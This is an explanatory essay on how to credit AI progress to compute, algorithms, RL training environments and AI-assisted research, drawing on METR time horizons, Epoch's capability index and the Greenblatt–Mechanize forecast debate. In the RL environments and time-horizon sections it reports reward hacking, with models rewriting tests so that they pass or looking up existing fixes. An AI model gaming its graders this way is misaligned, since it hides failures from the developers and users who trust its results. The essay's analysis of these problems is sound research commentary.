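# Can AI Progress Be Credited to One Factor? Attribution, Demonstrations and Forecasts

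## What it means to credit AI progress to one factor

Attribution of AI progress is the attempt to work out how much each ingredient of AI development contributes to the improvement of AI systems. These systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn to write, reason, program and operate other software from vast amounts of text and, increasingly, from practice on set tasks. They have improved quickly and fairly steadily since about 2020, while the favoured explanation has changed several times. Researchers and commentators have credited larger computers, then better algorithms, better data, training by trial and error, longer reasoning before an answer, and most recently AI systems that help to build their successors.

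People use explanations of past AI progress to forecast future progress. Someone who thinks one factor produced most of the past improvement will expect a slowdown when that factor runs short and a leap when developers find more of it. Whether this inference holds depends on what counts as a factor, how one measures improvement, and what "produced most of" can mean when the factors work together.

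### The inputs

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that chips perform to train a model, and it is the easiest input to quantify. The November 5, 2026 edition of *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows that the training compute of frontier language models (the most capable ones at a given time) has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Developers achieved this by running more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year.

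Algorithms are the model's design and the rules for adjusting it during training. Data is what the model learns from: web text, code, worked solutions and, increasingly, text written by other models. A post in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter groups the two as software because improving either lets developers reach the same ability with less training compute. Software progress is the fall in that compute requirement over time.

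Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by having it attempt tasks and adjusting it towards the attempts that score well. An RL environment consists of a task, a software setting for the model to work in, and a grader that scores the result. RL overlaps with the inputs above because it is an algorithm, it uses training compute, and its environments are a kind of data. Crediting a gain to RL therefore means crediting some mixture of all three. RL works best on tasks whose results a program can easily check, such as writing code that comes with a test suite.

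Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses each time it answers or carries out a task. A reasoning model uses a lot of it because it has learned through RL to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and lets it work in many steps. More inference compute or a better scaffold can raise a score without any change to the model.

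Research labour contributes to AI progress indirectly. People, and now AI agents, find the algorithms, build the environments and run the experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an account of how the company's researchers use coding agents, separates the inputs to research (agents, data, human labour, compute) from the research process and from its output, better models. This separation helps avoid double counting. A better algorithm is largely a product of research labour, so crediting both counts the same improvement twice.

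Nobody has a good estimate of how far one input can replace another. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Wiblin reviews the evidence in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2026. He reads the documentation for Anthropic's Claude Mythos model as a sign that the company considers compute a much more important research input than staff, though he admits he is reading between the lines.

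### Time horizon

A time horizon expresses an AI model's ability as a length of work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, then has models attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve that relates each model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human working time. The model's time horizon is the working time at which the curve passes 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, also gives the length at 80%, and its measurements are based on over a hundred software tasks.

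According to Wiblin's summary, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled about every four months since. Yearly growth therefore rose from about 3.3-fold to about eightfold. By mid-2026 the best models had reached the top of METR's task suite, so the suite could show little more than that they often completed work that takes a person 12 to 24 hours.

METR released an extended version of its task suite in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the second half of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were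 still improving exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

The doubling time is a less reliable measure of progress than a chart suggests. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps are tenfold. A year in which models crossed the easy range would look like a year of fast progress regardless of how the inputs changed.

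Analysis choices also affect the results more as fewer tasks remain that are hard for the models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that one correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated cheating, which they define as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. However, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a revised suite in January, and the new values mostly fell inside the old confidence intervals. The broad trend therefore held up when the tasks changed once, but individual estimates near the top of the range deserve much less trust.

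Wiblin adds some cautions about what the number means. The tasks are cleanly specified software work, which is probably what AI does best. The people who set the human times were new to each codebase, and an employee who knew it might in some cases need only a tenth as long. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, and the chance of success varies from task to task. METR's rule of thumb is that a model always completes about a third of the tasks at this length, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest.

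Time horizons are hard to use for attribution because they measure the combined effect of several factors. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons across 43 benchmarks for models that must answer without written reasoning. Under this restriction, frontier models such as GPT-5.5 can answer questions that take people about three minutes, and this horizon has doubled about once a year since 2019. The questions differ from METR's tasks, so subtracting one horizon from the other would be misleading. Still, the gap between three minutes and METR's horizon of 12 hours or more shows how much of the latter may depend on inference compute, scaffolds, and the training that teaches models to use them.

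Horizons on real work are shorter too. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take humans two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam treats such data as proof that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do at work, and argues that the gap is widening. His case for the first claim is strong, since the agents succeed on only 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, while the benchmark horizon is 12 hours or more.

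The growth rate is less clear. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 35% of the longer tasks in October, compared with 23% of tasks half as long in March, so the task length they could handle at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. A four-month doubling time would multiply that length by 3.4 over the same period, which these figures do not rule out. Naam compares task lengths at 80% success, and finds much slower growth from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

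### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other main yardstick combines many tests into one score. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and each one is informative only for a while: early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, stitched 38 benchmarks together using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They gave every model *m* a capability C and every benchmark *b* a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

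score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores at once. Two models need never have taken the same test, so long as other models link the tests that they did take.

The units are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. On that scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to the November 2026 edition of Epoch's dashboard, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.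 The reason for the difference is disputed.

ECI and time horizon show similar progress. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the others; the correlation was high (R² of 0.85). Frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year, which the line converts to a time horizon that grows about 7.6-fold a year, doubling roughly every four months. Linear growth in capability therefore corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon. Because the conversion comes from the same models, the match adds little independent confirmation.

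ECI also has weaknesses, most of which Ho and colleagues list. A single number cannot show that a model is strong in one field and weak in another. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and splitting one of them into two similar halves would double its weight. Scores also depend on the prompt, the scaffold and inference compute, so ECI, like the time horizon, reflects the combined effect of several inputs.

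### Effective compute and gains in months

To compare software with hardware, researchers translate a software improvement into the compute it saves. Suppose a new training method uses 10²⁴ FLOP to produce a model that the older method would need 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match. The compute efficiency gain is then 4. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, so the new model has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP relative to the older method.

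The definition is cleanest when an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every size of training run. Some innovations are scale-dependent, meaning that their compute efficiency gain grows as training compute grows, so their gain can only be quoted for a particular scale. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, causes a different problem, which Epoch AI's newsletter post describes. It lets a model reach an existing level of ability with very little compute but does little to push the frontier beyond that level, so multiplying a frontier training run's compute by the gain from distillation would give a fictitious number.

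With those exceptions in mind, effective compute offers a way to express a gain as time. Ho and colleagues found that, among models built to the same recipe, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Equal multiplications therefore bring equal steps in capability. If effective compute normally grows by a factor G in a year, its logarithm rises by ln(G) every twelve months. A one-off improvement that multiplies effective compute by *m* raises the logarithm by ln(m). The improvement is then worth

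months of progress = 12 × ln(m) / ln(G).

The steepness of the line between capability and compute drops out, which is convenient, because it is hard to measure.

If training compute grows fivefold a year and software improves threefold a year, G is 15, and a one-off fourfold gain is worth 12 × 1.386 / 2.708, or about 6 months. If software instead improves tenfold a year, G is 50, and the same gain is worth about 4 months.

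| One-off gain | Months if software progress is 3× a year (G = 15) | Months if software progress is 10× a year (G = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 4× | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| 10× | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| 100× | 20.4 | 14.1 |

Even a hundredfold gain is worth only one to two years of ordinary progress, because ordinary progress is so fast. For the same reason, anyone who believes that software improves very quickly should be less impressed by any single software improvement. The rate of software improvement is also far from settled. Epoch AI's newsletter post gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Across that interval, the value of a fourfold gain falls from 7 months of ordinary progress to 3.

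### Why a share of progress has no single value

The same logarithms can be used to divide credit between factors, but each factor's share then depends on how much the others contribute. If compute multiplies effective compute by 5 each year and software multiplies it by 3, compute's share is ln(5) / ln(15), or about 59%. If software instead multiplies it by 10 and compute's multiplier stays at 5, compute's share falls to 41%.

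That sensitivity comes from the way researchers estimate software progress. Training compute and better methods grew together, so a simple chart cannot separate their effects. Ho and colleagues therefore compared models within families of Meta's Llama models, where each family shares one recipe but its members differ in training compute. They used the slope of capability against compute within a family to estimate the effect of compute, and attributed the rest of the frontier's improvement to software. The slopes in the three families run from 0.12 to 0.20 capability units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Fivefold growth in compute then accounts for 0.19 to 0.32 of the yearly rise of 0.55, or 35% to 59%, depending only on which family's slope is used.

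Better measurement would narrow that range. It would not remove a further ambiguity, which appears even when every number is exact. Imagine that a model scores 10 on some test. Developers can give it more compute, a better algorithm, or both, and the scores come out as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Old algorithm | Better algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Old compute | 10 | 15 |
| More compute | 20 | 40 |

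Compute's share of the 30-point gain can correctly be calculated as either a third or five sixths, depending on which factor we count first. If we count compute first, it raises the score from 10 to 20, and the algorithm adds the other 20 points. If we count the algorithm first, it raises the score from 10 to 15, and compute adds the other 25 points to reach 40.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's winnings among its members, averages each factor's contribution over all the possible orders of adding the factors. Compute receives (10 + 25) / 2 = 17.5 points and the algorithm (20 + 5) / 2 = 12.5. These add up to 30, and neither share depends on which factor is added first. The rule is a fair way to divide a sum, but the 15 points that appear only when compute and algorithm are both present do not belong to either, and the rule splits them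 equally because there is no basis for any other split.

Another method is to measure how much would be lost without each factor. Removing the extra compute from the finished system lowers the score from 40 to 15, a loss of 25. Removing the better algorithm instead lowers it to 20, a loss of 20. The losses sum to 45, but the total gain was only 30. One researcher could therefore credit compute with 83% of the progress while another credited the algorithm with 67%, and both would have their arithmetic right. Testing each factor alone gives too low a total, because the separate gains of 10 and 5 account for only half of the improvement.

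The choice of scale also affects whether the two factors seem to interact. If the combined score had been 30 instead of 40, compute would have doubled the score and the algorithm would have raised it by half, in either order. The two would still seem to interact when measured in points, but not in logarithms, where each factor would get the same credit in either order. With a combined score of 40, some interaction remains on both scales.

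Real improvements do seem to interact. Epoch AI's newsletter post mentions reasoning training and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Both would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2 but probably became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. In the example, such algorithms would add almost nothing in the top row and a great deal in the bottom row.

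In practice, two of the four cells are usually missing. The historical record includes the old system and the new one, but rarely the old algorithm with the new compute, because no company spends a fortune training a model with methods it knows are outdated. As the same post notes, data on released models can't show what would have happened if OpenAI had scaled up GPT-4 tenfold with the techniques of its time. Filling in the missing cells requires experiments, which researchers outside the large companies can usually afford only at small scale, where interactions that depend on scale are hardest to see.

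### Three claims in one sentence

Suppose everyone agreed on a rule that credited compute with 17.5 of the 30 points. "Compute drives AI progress" could still mean several things. It could mean that growth in compute explains much of the past improvement. It could mean that improvement would have slowed if compute had stopped growing. Or it could mean that compute will produce above-trend progress, that is, faster improvement on a stated measure than a stated earlier trend predicts. People often switch between these claims within a paragraph, but evidence for one does not establish the others.

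Knowing that a factor accounts for a large share of past progress doesn't tell us how much progress would have happened without it. If chips had become scarce in 2022, companies would have moved money and people into data and algorithms and recovered some of the lost improvement. The 25-point loss in the example assumes that nobody reacts. Models can also depend on a factor that has no share in the progress from one to the next. Nearly all frontier language models use some version of the Transformer, a neural-network design from 2017. They would be far worse without it, but it accounts for none of the difference between two models that both use it.

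A factor can also be indispensable to progress for years without accelerating it. Wiblin reports an AI researcher's remark that some of the work that took a year of a doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon, partly because of shared code libraries. That is loosely a 365-fold rise in productivity, but it only kept the pace of progress roughly constant over the decade. Anthropic's research team also grew from tens of people to thousands without a radical change in its pace. If problems get harder as the field advances, inputs have to keep growing just to maintain the same pace.

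A factor produces above-trend progress only if it contributes more than it did during the period that set the trend. The trend already includes fivefold yearly growth in training compute, as well as software gains, so another year of the same compute growth predicts progress at the usual rate. Suppose that software progress normally runs at threefold a year and that one discovery, worth fourfold, makes up all of this year's software progress. By the formula, the discovery is worth 6 months. But only the 4/3 by which it exceeds the usual threefold gain is above trend, and that is worth little more than one month.

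A recent claim about Anthropic shows how much these readings can differ. METR spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of ECI (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

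AI assistance accounts for 80% of the speed-up in Anthropic's progress, which is easy to misread as 80% of the progress itself. Of every 1.9 units of improvement at the new pace, 1 would have happened at the old pace and 0.9 is extra. AI assistance gets credit for 80% of the extra, or 0.72 units, which is about 38% of current progress if AI did little for the earlier pace. Compute gets no credit for the acceleration but may well account for a large part of the rest of the progress.

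The acceleration itself is uncertain, because any claim that progress is above trend depends on an uncertain estimate of the trend. Lorica notes that the estimate of acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative. Short data series also produce false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated capability data with no acceleration in it, the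 method detected one 38% of the time on average.

A factor can also lift growth above trend for a while and then stop doing so, even if developers keep using as much of it. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, bases its forecast on this possibility. Time horizons were then growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and the post predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending. A company that raises RL from 1% to 10% of its training compute gets a one-time tenfold increase in RL, on top of the growth of its whole budget. Once RL reaches 50%, its share can at most double, and after that RL can grow only as fast as the budget.

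## The 2025 forecast that better training environments would speed up progress

A company can also improve RL without using more compute, by giving the model better tasks to practise on. In 2025 some people in the field expected this alone to produce a leap in progress. They reasoned that AI companies had used a lot of compute for RL on poor tasks, so large gains would come once good tasks arrived. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, disagreed. He thought better tasks would contribute a lot to progress but would not raise it above the existing trend.

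### What an RL environment contains

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at startups that build RL environments. An environment's software setting determines what the model can do, such as run code or click buttons. In a typical coding environment, the model gets a software project with a bug, and the grader runs the project's tests to see whether the model fixed it. Another environment is a copy of Airbnb's website, where the model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. A copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one.

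During training, the model attempts the same task many times, and the training program compares the scores. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) describes this method, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. It works only if the scores differ, which they don't when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%. At 2%, the model has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts (1 − 0.98⁶⁴). One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

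A poor grader undermines training because the model learns whatever earns a high score. Suppose 2 of 64 attempts fix the bug and 6 others rewrite the tests so that they pass. A grader that checks only the test results gives all 8 the same score, and the model learns to cheat more than it learns to fix bugs. Researchers call this reward hacking. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited tests in this way, according to Patel and Kourabi. Models have also looked up later versions of a project that already contained the fix.

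Some faults are unrelated to cheating. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many website copies on the market are too buggy to be useful for training. Even sound tests may not distinguish a well-designed solution from a clumsy one.

### The case for a jump

*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) predicted that training with reinforcement learning (RL) across thousands of varied environments would produce models that adapt quickly to tasks they have never seen. Barnett and his colleagues work at Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments. They compared RL in mid-2025 to language models before OpenAI's GPT-3, when developers usually had to train a separate model for each kind of job. GPT-3 had learned from so much text that it could pick up a new job from a few examples. They thought RL had not yet reached that stage, because models still practised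 on narrow sets of tasks and did badly outside them.

Their numbers suggest that RL had barely begun. DeepSeek-R1 practised on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes per problem, a person would need around six years of continuous work to do them all. People would have needed tens of thousands of years to write GPT-3's training text. R1's RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. A thousand times as much would bring RL close to the amount of compute frontier developers were using for pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. At R1's ratio of compute to tasks, that would require tasks that would take a person about 6,000 years to complete.

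To get so many, Barnett and colleagues proposed having models rebuild existing software from a detailed specification. A grader would check whether the copy behaves exactly like the original. There is plenty of software to copy, and the models would have to work carefully for long periods and recover from their own mistakes.

Poor tasks also waste the compute spent on them. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assumed that an attempt would soon use 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at $15 per million. With 64 attempts per training run, a task would use $480 of compute in one run, or $2,400 over five. Paying only $100 for the task itself would then make little sense.

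These points make a jump plausible. If companies had been training on bad tasks, much of their RL compute was producing little, and good tasks would make all of that compute more productive at once. The companies already had the chips and the money to do this. Mechanize had a commercial interest in this conclusion, and both essays end by advertising jobs for engineers to build environments. That doesn't make the arithmetic wrong, but neither essay measures how much a better set of tasks improves a model.

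### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt had made a similar prediction himself. At the start of 2025, he thought larger RL runs might bring very fast progress, perhaps an 8-hour time horizon by August. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that progress had probably been somewhat faster than its historical rate, but without any very large jump. Some people answered that the RL so far hadn't been a fair test because the environments were bad. He responded in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), published in September.

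Companies had been acquiring better environments throughout late 2024 and 2025, and he expected that a substantial part of the progress in that period came from them. The trend therefore already included these gains, so further improvement of the same kind would help keep progress on the trend but not push it above the trend.

He then explains how progress can follow a steady trend even when people inside AI companies report dramatic advances. The trend is the sum of many hard-won advances, and many of them look big enough to the people working on them to break the trend. Someone at an AI company in 2025 could see that better environments would make models much more capable. But people at the same companies could presumably have said something similar about other ideas in earlier years, and those ideas had produced the ordinary rate of progress.

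Progress at the usual rate therefore normally involves promising ideas. Without them, Greenblatt would have expected progress to slow. He thinks they have kept coming because the effort to find and develop them has grown exponentially.

A company that assigns more engineers to environments also takes them away from other work, which Greenblatt expected to be nearly as valuable. Suppose that a team could produce three months' worth of progress by building environments, or two months' worth by improving algorithms (the numbers are invented). Moving the team from algorithms to environments would then gain the company one month of progress, though someone who looked only at the environments would count three.

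He still expected environments to contribute substantially to AI progress over the next year or two, though probably not to be the most important factor. He also stressed that progress on trend is fast. Simple extrapolation implied that within three years AI would complete half of the easily checked, self-contained software tasks that take a professional a month. He allowed that a rare breakthrough could break the trend, and that the trend itself could speed up or slow down.

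### Three objections

Companies may have only just begun to take environments seriously, in which case environments had contributed little to the existing trend and most of their effect was still to come. Greenblatt replied that companies are always changing their priorities, and that the trend already reflects such changes. He conceded that progress would be above trend if environments were a much better use of resources than whatever they replaced, but he saw little public evidence that they were.

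Later reporting gives this objection some support. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a product head at the data company Scale AI says that more than half of the company's training work involved RL by February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. That would place much of the shift after Greenblatt's post. However, one contractor's workload is weak evidence, especially since several AI companies had mostly stopped using Scale after Meta absorbed much of it.

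Greenblatt expected AI help with building environments to speed up progress gradually. Another objection holds that AI systems will soon build good environments themselves and that progress will then take off. He saw no reason to expect a sudden threshold, because models can help people build mediocre environments long before they can build good ones alone. He guessed that engineers take a few days to make a new class of high-quality environments. If so, a model would need a time horizon of at least 24 hours at an 80% success rate to do this mostly by itself, which he expected in about three years. He accepted, however, that models making their own training tasks could eventually accelerate progress.

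Part of this work was already automated by January 2026. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a public pipeline that starts with 450,000 code changes from GitHub. A language model works out how to install each project, and the pipeline keeps a task only if the original programmers' fix makes a failing test pass without breaking others. About 21,000 tasks remain. This is the kind of gradual help that Greenblatt expected, because the pipeline mostly converts existing human work into tasks. In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* suggested that a developer who waits long enough might as well have GPT-6 Astra make an environment for producing slides instead of buying one. If models can do that reliably, Greenblatt's three-year estimate was too cautious for at least some environments.

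The last objection is that companies waste much of the compute in their largest training runs and will see fast progress once they stop. Greenblatt agreed that they waste some, because they get only one or a few attempts at each new scale, often on unfamiliar computer clusters. By the time they have learned to train well at that scale, they are moving to a larger one. But this means some waste will probably always remain, and the trend already includes it.

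He also argued that fixing the mistakes could hardly increase effective compute more than fourfold, because a company wasting more than that could do better by training at a quarter of the scale until it had solved the problems. He equated a fourfold gain with about half a year of progress. By the formula in the previous section, this corresponds to effective compute growing 16-fold a year.

Greenblatt applied similar reasoning to the advance behind OpenAI's result at the 2025 mathematics olympiad. He guessed that the advance was equivalent to less than three months of progress in software work.

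### What would prove him wrong

The claim that a trend already accounts for an advance can fit almost any outcome. If progress stays steady, the claim looks correct, and if progress speeds up, its defenders can say that the advance was one of the rare breakthroughs. The claim is testable only if people agree beforehand on the trend and on how to measure progress.

Whether a forecast counts as a speed-up depends on which past trend it is compared with. In August 2025 Greenblatt put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. He expected about 170 days for the next two years, which would be a slowdown from 2025 but a speed-up over the long-run trend.

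Even a clear break in the trend wouldn't show that environments had caused it. A direct test would train two copies of the same pretrained model with equal RL compute, one on last year's tasks and the other on this year's. Repeating this for earlier years would show how much better environments normally add. Greenblatt would be wrong if, say, the improvement in tasks had added two months of progress in each earlier year and eight in the latest. His premise that better tasks helped to drive the trend would be wrong if they had added nothing in earlier years.

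AI companies could run this experiment, but outsiders have to rely on weaker evidence. A sudden improvement only at companies that had just bought good environments would count against Greenblatt's view. Kourabi and Patel believe that access to environments from American vendors played a huge part in the gains of two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. But a company that buys more environments usually also uses more compute for RL, and their account does not separate the two effects.

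His point about moving effort also assumes that companies already divide their resources fairly well, so that no neglected activity is far more valuable than the rest. This is a reasonable guess at best, because the industry is young and reorganises constantly.

### What a billion dollars buys

Greenblatt estimated how much companies could afford to spend on environments. He put total spending in 2025 at perhaps $30 billion for OpenAI and $6 billion for Anthropic. A twentieth of that for environments would be $1.5 billion and $300 million, so a budget of $1 billion seemed realistic for a large company. The table shows what $1 billion would buy and how much it would cost to train on all the tasks. He guessed that training on a hard software task uses between $10 and $1,000 of compute, while Erdil and colleagues estimated $2,400 over five training runs.

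| Price per task | Tasks for $1 billion | Compute to use them all, at $10 to $1,000 each | Compute to use them all, at $2,400 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 million | $100 million to $10 billion | $24 billion |
| $1,000 | 1 million | $10 million to $1 billion | $2.4 billion |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | $1 million to $100 million | $240 million |

If the higher estimate is right, ten million cheap tasks would be a bad purchase, because using them would cost more than the $19 billion that Barber and Denain report OpenAI was projected to spend on all its research compute in 2026. A commenter on the Redwood Research post thought Greenblatt's compute figures were too low by a factor of ten or a hundred, which would also favour buying fewer, better tasks.

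Actual prices fall in the middle of his range. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly priced a task at $200 to $2,000 and said $20,000 was possible but rare. A billion dollars would therefore buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. By comparison, DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, according to Kourabi and Patel. The environment itself can cost extra. A copy of a website sells for about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack for around $300,000. A buyer who wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much.

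Total spending is much harder to estimate. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Yet Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's spending with vendors of coding and computer-use environments at only tens of millions a year. Wing is an investor in one such vendor, Bespoke Labs (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*), so it has little reason to understate the market's size. Its estimate leaves out other kinds of environment and any that Anthropic builds itself, but the gap between the two figures is still more than tenfold.

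Revenue figures are not enough to test the forecast. Mercor, which supplies experts and training data to AI companies, reached annualised revenue of $2 billion in the summer of 2026, according to Inc. Russia, but it sells much besides environments. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that the roughly $500 million a year that Chinese AI companies spend with American data firms also covers much besides environments.

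Even $1 billion a year on environments would be small compared with spending on compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.93 billion of compute for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $1 billion would equal about 8% of a year's compute spending on that work.

Barber and Denain's interviewees had more trouble managing experts and checking their work than finding them, so money was also not the main constraint. In November 2026, ChinaTalk reported that companies were still wasting time and money on bad environments, and that Chinese developers copy American companies' purchases to avoid this. If a company needs a long time to turn money into good tasks, its models will improve gradually, which supports Greenblatt's expectation of no sudden jump.

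### How the forecast turned out

The two main measures of progress give different results. Since September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen at a nearly steady rate of about 14 points a year. By this measure, neither better environments nor anything else produced above-trend progress.

Measured time horizons grew faster than Greenblatt expected. He forecast a doubling time of 170 days, or about 4.4-fold growth a year, compared with the eightfold growth since mid-2024. By April 2026 he put the doubling time for 2025 at roughly three and a half months, shorter than the 135 days he had reported in August. METR revised its task suite in between, which may account for part of the change.

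Under Ho and colleagues' conversion, the usual yearly rise in capability also corresponds to roughly eightfold growth in time horizon, which helps reconcile these results. Progress continued at roughly its post-2024 pace on both measures, and Greenblatt's number was wrong mainly because he expected time horizons to grow more slowly than this pace. His broader claim, that environments would not push progress above the trend, was more accurate. Anthropic's recent acceleration may be an exception, but METR tentatively attributed most of it to AI assistance with research.

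In April 2026, Greenblatt revised his forecast in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering). He raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 to just under 30%. It had been 25% in early 2025 and about 15% that August. By full automation he means that a company could dismiss all its human researchers and slow down by only about 5%. He also now expected progress to be faster in 2026 than in 2025, after earlier expecting it to be somewhat slower.

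Several surprises led to the change. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 performed well above his expectations, and then Opus 4.6 exceeded them again. In his own trials and other people's, models completed very large programming tasks. He had thought time horizons on easily checked software tasks would be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite, and he raised this estimate to around 20 times, possibly more than 100. He also expected a large increase in training compute during 2026, probably mostly for pretraining, and bigger gains from better scaffolds.

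### Whether environments caused the surprise

He doesn't list better environments among his main reasons, though they may have contributed to the stronger models. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and they credit 18 months of improvement to post-training and RL compute. This is good evidence that RL matters, but we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from better tasks and how much from more compute.

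Greenblatt attributes more of the models' success on easily checked tasks to what happens after training. A company can train a model on such tasks with an automatic grader, but the model can also write its own tests while it works and correct its program until they pass. He compares these tasks with others that a company can grade during training but that the model can't easily check. If good graders in training were the main cause of the success, models should do almost as well on the second kind. His impression is that they do much worse, and that the further drop is smaller when the company can't grade the tasks either. This suggests that inference compute and scaffolds matter more than training graders, though he gives no figures.

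The broad ability that Barnett and colleagues predicted has also been slow to appear. Scale AI's product head told Kantrowitz that skills from RL carry over somewhat to new situations, but with "fundamental limitations". Greenblatt found that models still had poor judgment in many domains, particularly where RL is difficult, and that their judgment was improving much more slowly than their general ability to carry out long tasks.

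One result supports Barnett and colleagues. Greenblatt found models especially good at writing replacements for existing software, the kind of task they had proposed for training. If AI companies followed that advice on a large scale, better environments may explain much of what surprised him. But a model can also reliably check its copy against the existing program as it works, so models might have become good at these tasks even without special training.

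## The 22,000-fold efficiency gain credited to algorithms

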